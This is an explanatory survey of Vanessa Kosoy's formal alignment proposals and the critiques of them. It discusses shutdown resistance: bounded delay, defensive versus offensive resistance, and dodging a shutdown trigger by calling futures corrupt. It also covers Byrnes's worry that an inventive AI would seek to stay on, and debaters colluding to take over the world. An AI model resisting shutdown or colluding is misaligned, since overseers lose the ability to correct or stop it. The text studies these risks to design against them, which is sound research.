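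Because the bound applies to any algorithm, it could also cover AI systems that nobody fully understands. Kosoy suggested that such a system could attach a formal certificate of safety to each action. People would then have to trust only the procedure that checks the certificates, and that procedure doesn't require AI. Designers would need the regret bound only to prove that the system is also good at pursuing the user's goals. The untrusted part could still be dangerous if its computations produced a harmful program that could affect the world without going through the AI's official outputs. Kosoy thought Turing reinforcement learning could prevent this if the core agent has low dangerousness and is too weak to create such a program without the attached computer.

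### What the bound implies for shutdown

Kosoy considers a case in which the user tries to shut the AI down and the baseline is to comply. The AI can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without doing irreversible damage, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible to the user to stop the attempts.

If the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown, every round of defensive resistance loses some value. If the loss is 0.5 points per round and the AI's dangerousness may not exceed 2 points, the AI could resist for at most four rounds before complying. Offensive resistance causes a permanent loss, which at the same rate would reach 40 points over 80 rounds, far above the limit.

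The bound limits the loss that resistance can cause but does not forbid resistance. Nayebi (2026) sets stricter requirements, including that the agent must not stop humans from pressing the shutdown button or seek to press it itself. Kosoy's bound would allow a short delay, and more resistance if the user's own beliefs counted against the shutdown, for instance because a child had pressed the button by accident.

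A bound on the loss would still be useful. Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The shutdown problem* suggesting that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Kosoy compares the bound with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out a person's goals from their behaviour. That approach guarantees nothing when the AI's model of the person is wrong, and Kosoy knew of no general guarantee for it even when the model is right.

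### Whether any AI can meet the bound

A useful AI would have to keep its dangerousness low for every S and still meet the regret bound whenever it can model the user. Kosoy thinks this is possible because the AI can check its model of the user without assuming anything about how the user thinks. It treats the user's beliefs as a table of questions and answers, draws questions at random from a fixed source, predicts each answer and then asks the user. If it gets 3,000 in a row right, then however complex the user is, it can be 95% confident that it would mispredict fewer than one in 1,000 questions from that source.

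The AI could then take only actions that this tested knowledge shows to be safe. If it never finds a model that predicts the answers, it may have no effective strategy, but it can stay safe by keeping to the baseline.

The argument assumes that the table changes only slowly. Kosoy admits that this is probably unrealistic, since people may answer ordinary questions differently depending on the order they hear them in. She responds that if someone's beliefs are incoherent enough to allow several equally plausible readings, learning any one of them should be enough. Another problem is that the test measures accuracy on typical questions, but an action's safety may depend on an unusual one.

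Kosoy then gave a stronger argument against feasibility, based on debate. In a debate, the user's answer counts only if it would survive every rebuttal. The AI can become certain of how the user would answer a given question, but in the worst case it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change that answer. Even if 3,000 rebuttals fail to change the user's answer, the next might expose a mistake the others missed. Kosoy concluded that the dangerousness bound seems infeasible if dialogic reinforcement learning requires debate.

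This is a problem for the 2019 protocol, which relies on refutations to catch misleading annotations. Without debate, the AI could predict the user's answers perfectly and still be wrong about what the user thought the questions meant. Kosoy said the main question about the bound was its feasibility, and left that question open.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy later gave a separate reason to be wary of debate, based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which an agent cares about which programs the universe runs. In the original version, an agent could never prefer that a program not run. Debate requires one side's gain to be the other's loss, which this rule makes impossible. Two debaters would do better to take over the world together and then run each debater's code with an input indicating that it has won. Kosoy has since proposed a version of the theory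 without the rule, so this problem may not be permanent.

### The "universe W" variant

Kosoy also suggested a way for the user to stop an AI whose basic assumptions are wrong. The designers give a small prior probability to a "universe W", which means roughly "all my assumptions are wrong, need to shut down immediately". In W, shutting down is worth far more than anything else the AI could do. The prior also includes the assumption that the user understands the question "W?" perfectly, without any annotation.

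The AI shuts down as soon as it assigns a high enough probability to the user answering yes at any future point when they are free from corruption. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to ask. If shutting down gains 1,000 points when W is true and loses 1 point when W is false, the AI should shut down once the probability of W exceeds about one in 1,000. The designers would have to set the initial probability of W below that threshold, or the AI would shut down immediately.

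An AI could try to avoid this by concluding that almost every future in which the user says yes is corrupt. Kosoy therefore makes corrupt futures count in favour of shutdown as well. W also becomes more likely, without the user's help, if the AI notices a clear pattern that contradicts its built-in assumptions. The AI may then shut down, which gives the design an extra sanity check.

The variant still needs some part of the AI to work properly, in this case the meaning of "W?". Kosoy later described this as a paradox about correctable AI in general. People want to be able to correct an AI in case they built it wrongly, but the same mistake might have made it unwilling to accept correction, so designers have to assume that some part is sound. Kosoy's later Hippocratic principle relies instead on trustworthy information about the user.

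Kosoy acknowledges that the variant only adds safety to a system that is already close to safe, because the AI may have released malicious programs into the world before the user decides to confirm W. Kosoy would have preferred the AI to undo everything it had done and then shut down, but nobody has a precise definition of "undo everything".

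## The query game and Kosoy's later alignment protocols

Kosoy's criteria describe what a dialogic AI should achieve, but none comes with an algorithm that provably achieves it. As a mathematical starting point, Kosoy proposed a much smaller problem, a game in which the agent asks questions for a while and then takes a single action.

### The query game

The agent has a set of actions, a set of queries and a set of annotations. A "world" gives every action a reward between 0 and 1 and labels each query-annotation pair as good, bad or ugly. The user's beliefs assign probabilities to worlds. The agent doesn't know these beliefs, but it has a list of candidates and a prior probability for each.

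In each round the agent either acts, which yields the reward and ends the game, or asks an annotated query. A good query returns the expected value of some quantity according to the user's beliefs. A bad query returns nothing, and the agent can try again. An ugly query ends the game with zero reward, much as a manipulative question might permanently ruin the dialogue.

Kosoy wants an algorithm that asks few queries and achieves nearly as much expected reward, under the user's beliefs, as an agent that knew those beliefs from the start.

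Suppose there are two equally likely candidates. Under one, the user expects action a to have a value of 0.9 and action b a value of 0.2. Under the other, the user expects values of 0.3 and 0.8. An agent that acts without asking should choose a, for an average of 0.6. An agent that knew the user's beliefs would average (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Asking for the value of a identifies the correct candidate, because the answer is either 0.9 or 0.3. If the query has probability p of being ugly and otherwise gets an answer, asking has an expected value of 0.85 × (1 − p). This exceeds 0.6 only if p is below about 29%.

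Bad queries only waste time. Suppose each new annotation independently has a 50% chance of getting an answer, a 40% chance of getting none and a 10% chance of ending the game. Asking once and then acting is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.665. An agent that keeps trying new annotations gets an answer before a disaster five times out of six, which is worth about 0.71.

The labels are part of the world, so the agent can also ask about its own queries. Suppose the user thinks one annotation has a 5% chance of being ugly and another a 50% chance, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Picking one at random has a value of about 0.62, hardly better than not asking. If the agent first uses a harmless query to identify the safer annotation, the value rises to about 0.81.

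The number of queries matters because each one adds risk. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, an agent needs about ten queries if each rules out half of the remaining candidates, but about 500 on average if each can test only one. At a 1% risk per query, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving ten queries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

If every query is ugly, no algorithm can do better than acting blind, so any useful bound needs further assumptions. Kosoy did not state a bound of her own, but asked researchers to propose assumptions and to prove both positive and negative results. She suggested starting with bounds that depend on the sizes of the four sets, then looking for a finer measure similar to the VC dimension, which measures how rich a set of classification rules is.

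Even a full solution to the query game would cover only part of the 2019 scheme. In the game, every answer is accurate, the user's beliefs never change, and the agent acts only once, so it can't learn by experiment.

### A regret bound for language feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues, who study language-model agents, have since proved a bound for a related problem. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2026), the agent never sees its reward and learns only from comments in ordinary language.

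In each round, the agent takes an action and reads a comment on it. A hypothesis is a text that fully describes the task, such as a description of a user's taste in films. From any hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward for each action. A "verifier" scores how strongly a hypothesis conflicts with a comment. The true hypothesis must be among those the agent considers, and on average it must fit the comments at least as well as any other.

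The algorithm, HELiX, strikes off hypotheses that fit the comments clearly worse than the best one does. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis promises. Over T rounds, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, its total regret is at most

T^(3/4) · (ln N)^(1/4) · √d

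where N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Regret per round therefore falls with the fourth root of the horizon, as in Kosoy's delegative theorem.

The quantity d, the "transfer eluder dimension", is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward can remain uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. Suppose the agent must find a hidden solution of five steps with ten options for each. If the feedback indicates only whether the whole solution is right, d is on the order of 10⁵. If it identifies the first wrong step, d is on the order of 50, and if it also corrects that step, d is on the order of 5.

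Language can therefore speed up learning enormously, which supports Kosoy's hope of learning a user's values through dialogue. But HELiX doesn't address the dangers that shaped the dialogic scheme. The comments are trustworthy on average, so there is no equivalent of an ugly query. The world has no memory, so no action can do lasting damage and the agent can safely try whatever looks most promising. In the earlier two-lever example, this strategy would wreck the machine half the time. HELiX also measures regret against the true rewards rather than the user's beliefs.

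Xu and colleagues also built a version in which a language model proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions. This version collected more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper. The theorem doesn't cover it, because it depends on the model proposing varied, plausible hypotheses and scoring actions fairly.

### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy's own work moved towards schemes that require less of the user. In March 2021 she proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. For someone who has such an AI, the principle implies that running it is at least as good, from that person's point of view, as continuing to think about better designs.

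Formally, the AI has a prior over possible universes, and Kosoy requires that

average over universes of max(0, value if the user acts − value if the AI acts) ≤ ε

for some small ε, whatever event marks the moment of measurement. Because of the maximum, a gain in one universe can't make up for a loss in another. If the AI gains 0.3 in one universe and loses 0.1 in another that is equally likely, it does good on average, but the left-hand side is 0.05. The requirement resembles the dangerousness bound, with the user's own conduct as the baseline.

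As in delegative reinforcement learning, the AI can always hand control to the user. An AI that always does so satisfies the principle but is useless. Kosoy outlined Hippocratic timeline-driven learning to show that a useful AI could also satisfy the principle.

The user works on a task that either succeeds or fails, for example building a defence against hostile AI. The user keeps reporting a timeline giving the chances of success and failure by various dates if they carry on alone, instead of answering formal questions. The AI learns to predict what the user would do and what they would report afterwards. Some reports may be false because something has manipulated the user or hacked the input, and Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure.

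The AI then quantilizes over short periods, such as an hour. The trusted distribution covers what the user might do in that time, and the AI ranks the options by how hopeful the user's report would be at the end.

Suppose the user gives the project a 30% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of failing within the hour. If the AI draws from the top tenth of options, the chance of corruption in that hour is at most 1%. If the reports after those options would average 33%, corrupted reports can account for at most one percentage point of this, so the real chance of success, by the user's beliefs, is at least 32%. That improves on the user's 30%, and the AI can repeat the process in the next hour.

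The short period is essential. Over the whole project, the user expects to fail 70% of the time, and dividing 0.7 by 0.1 gives a bound above 1. Such a bound rules nothing out, so most of the apparent successes might be false reports.

A commenter asked whether this confines the AI to things the user might do. Kosoy agreed and described the restriction as a trade-off for safety, but said that quantilization only shows that the principle can be achieved. An AI that maximises the user's expected utility within the Hippocratic limit might find better strategies. Kosoy later noted that the first version of the protocol was not entirely right and linked to a revised one.

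The principle also discourages the AI from resisting changes to its design. To resist, it would have to be confident that resistance does no harm in nearly every universe it considers possible. Under the timeline protocol, it would also need a plan that stays close to what the user might do anyway and ends with the user reporting better prospects. Kosoy thinks such a plan is unlikely to exist.

### Can the AI surpass the user's judgement?

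Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people consider bad. An AI that stays within situations the user approves of might never find such moves. Even when the user approves of a strong move, it may be for the wrong reasons.

Kosoy answered that the user can have good reason to trust a move without understanding it, for example by knowing that it came from an exhaustive search of the game. More generally, the AI can have information that the user lacks, including the results of large computations. Under the timeline protocol, the AI would look for a short sequence of moves that leads to a position the user rates highly but would need luck to reach. Repeating this should give play well above the user's level, though below that of a program that simply tries to win. Kosoy conceded that such an AI might not compete with an unconstrained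 one but thought it might be good enough.

Steiner also worried that an AI with some overwhelmingly attractive goal, such as turning off the stars to save energy for later, could reach it through a series of acceptable-looking steps. Kosoy replied that the AI in the protocol has no such distant goal and ranks each short manoeuvre only by the user's evaluation at the end of it. Steiner accepted this but pointed out that the protocol then depends heavily on those evaluations. In chess, a player who overrates having an extra pawn would repeatedly end up with an extra pawn and poor prospects. The AI would still satisfy the principle, which only guarantees improvement according to the player's own beliefs.

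### Byrnes on starting from formal criteria

Steven Byrnes used the timeline protocol as the main example in his 2021 review of Kosoy's approach. He granted that the system would be safe if the AI predicted the user's actions and later reports accurately enough, but he doubted whether anyone could safely build such a predictor.

Suppose the user is about to type a new idea in an essay on AI safety. To judge whether the idea will improve the user's prospects, the AI must already have had the same idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes thinks an AI this inventive needs reinforcement learning on its own thoughts, which would make it seek out useful ideas. It could then discover that staying switched on helps it think, and try to stay on.

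Byrnes thinks the method of starting from a formal criterion runs into trouble here. Kosoy argues that an AI with a regret bound won't seize its off-switch, because seizing it would score badly and the bound rules out bad scores. Byrnes found this suspiciously easy. If inventive algorithms tend to develop their own goals, he argued, nobody can prove a good regret bound for them without addressing that tendency directly. The proofs would have to discuss deception and other failures at length, which ordinary regret proofs don't do.

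Kosoy compared the method to cryptography, where a proof of a protocol's security covers every attack allowed by its assumptions, without listing them. She didn't think the method was too easy, because such a proof takes a great deal of work. She agreed that a capable AI has to learn how to think, and said Turing reinforcement learning was meant to formalise this. In her framework, an AI's hidden goals appear as hostile hypotheses in its prior.

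The cryptographic analogy explains why a proof would be worth having, but it gives no reason to expect one for algorithms as inventive as the protocol needs. Kosoy's existing bounds are for much simpler learners.

### Inferring values without asking

In April 2022 Kosoy proposed a protocol in which the user doesn't have to answer questions or report anything. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021, according to AXRP episode 14 (2022). In that theory the user is one of the programs the universe runs, so an AI that works out which programs are running could in principle find the user among them.

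Kosoy called the protocol PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". In the detection step, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents whose choices led to its existence. In the classification step, it decides which of them are the people it should serve, rather than, for example, earlier AI systems. It then assists those people by inferring their goals and pursuing them.

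Kosoy renamed the protocol "physicalist superimitation" and described it at greater length in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A superimitator of a weak chess player would infer that the player wants to win and play to win, instead of copying the player's weak moves.

A well-known difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour is that any behaviour perfectly fulfils the goal "behave exactly like this". Kosoy therefore scores each possible goal by how well the behaviour achieves it, minus a penalty for how long the goal takes to describe. The trick goal takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so the penalty cancels its advantage.

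To pick out the user, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person. The person sees everything the AI outputs and the AI watches the person through a camera, so each quickly affects the other. No other agent has such a close causal loop with the AI early on. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for an agent in this position. It discards the hypothesis if it finds none or more than one, and otherwise infers the agent's goals. It then chooses the policy that does best on average over the remaining hypotheses, judging outcomes in each universe by the goals of the user there.

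The AI infers the user's values only from the user's past before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change what they want. The earlier equilibrium criterion protected the user's values only until they changed.

Kosoy acknowledges that the protocol is still informal. It defines what the AI should optimise but gives no practical algorithm for optimising it. If the room contains another agent, or the test for what counts as an agent is badly calibrated, the AI may serve the wrong agent. The original theory also doesn't allow an agent to prefer that a program not run, so the AI would ignore any such preference the user had. Kosoy later called this restriction by far the biggest problem with the theory.

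A further difficulty is that a powerful AI might come to believe a hostile hypothesis, namely that it lives in a simulation whose makers want to sway its decisions, while the user, who has less influence, sees no reason to believe anything similar. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will end up with similar beliefs. Anyone simulating what the AI sees would also have to simulate the user it is watching, so both should find the simulation equally likely. The conjecture is informal, and it helps only if people resemble physicalist agents, which Kosoy regards as unclear.

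The specification also does not require the AI to keep deferring to the user. Once the AI is confident of the user's goals, it acts on them and treats any later objection only as further evidence about those goals. Kosoy omits this requirement deliberately. She regards corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction, as a rather unnatural concept that is hard to formalise, although she thinks weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle may be feasible.

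The three schemes ask quite different things of the user:

| Scheme | What the user does | What the scheme assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogic reinforcement learning | Judges annotations and answers questions about beliefs and values | Can answer enough questions reliably, and few questions are manipulative |
| Hippocratic timeline protocol | Works on the task and reports the chances of success and failure | Gives well-calibrated reports unless corrupted, and doesn't expect to fail soon |
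| Physicalist superimitation | Interacts with the AI when it first starts | Behaves enough like an agent with goals for the AI to infer them |

Protocols that involve the user less rely more on theory. A dialogic AI can ask a person whether they avoid a lever out of fear or dislike. Without that answer, a superimitator has to infer the reason using a general theory of agents, which Kosoy has not finished.

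### What Kosoy kept from the dialogic scheme

Kosoy doesn't mention dialogic reinforcement learning in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She calls physicalist superimitation the only protocol she knows of with "a story for robust inner alignment", meaning an account of how to keep hostile hypotheses from taking over the AI. This implies that the dialogic scheme, which she considered the most promising in 2019, lacks such an account.

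The goal has hardly changed. In 2023 Kosoy still defined alignment by the user's own beliefs and values, as in the subjective regret bound. She also kept Turing reinforcement learning but renamed it "metacognitive agents", because "reinforcement learning" suggests a world without traps. In a later comment she called the framework increasingly important. The safe baseline policy reappears in a research direction called "expanding safety envelope". In this setting, the agent starts with actions known to be safe, uses them to discover more safe actions, and must do nearly as well as the best policy it could discover this way.

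Learning values from people remains one of Kosoy's aims. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she said she wanted her theory of agents to include humans partly to formalise how an AI learns their values. In a later post, she listed value learning as one strategy for alignment and handing alignment research over to AI as another.

Her treatment of fickle users, once a central challenge, has changed more. In 2023 Kosoy preferred to start by modelling a person as a single agent with fixed goals, and to attribute most irrational behaviour to limited information, limited computing power or noise. She allowed that the theory might later need to cover people whose preferences change over time, but thought the problem might disappear if a person's successive selves cooperate well enough to act as one agent.
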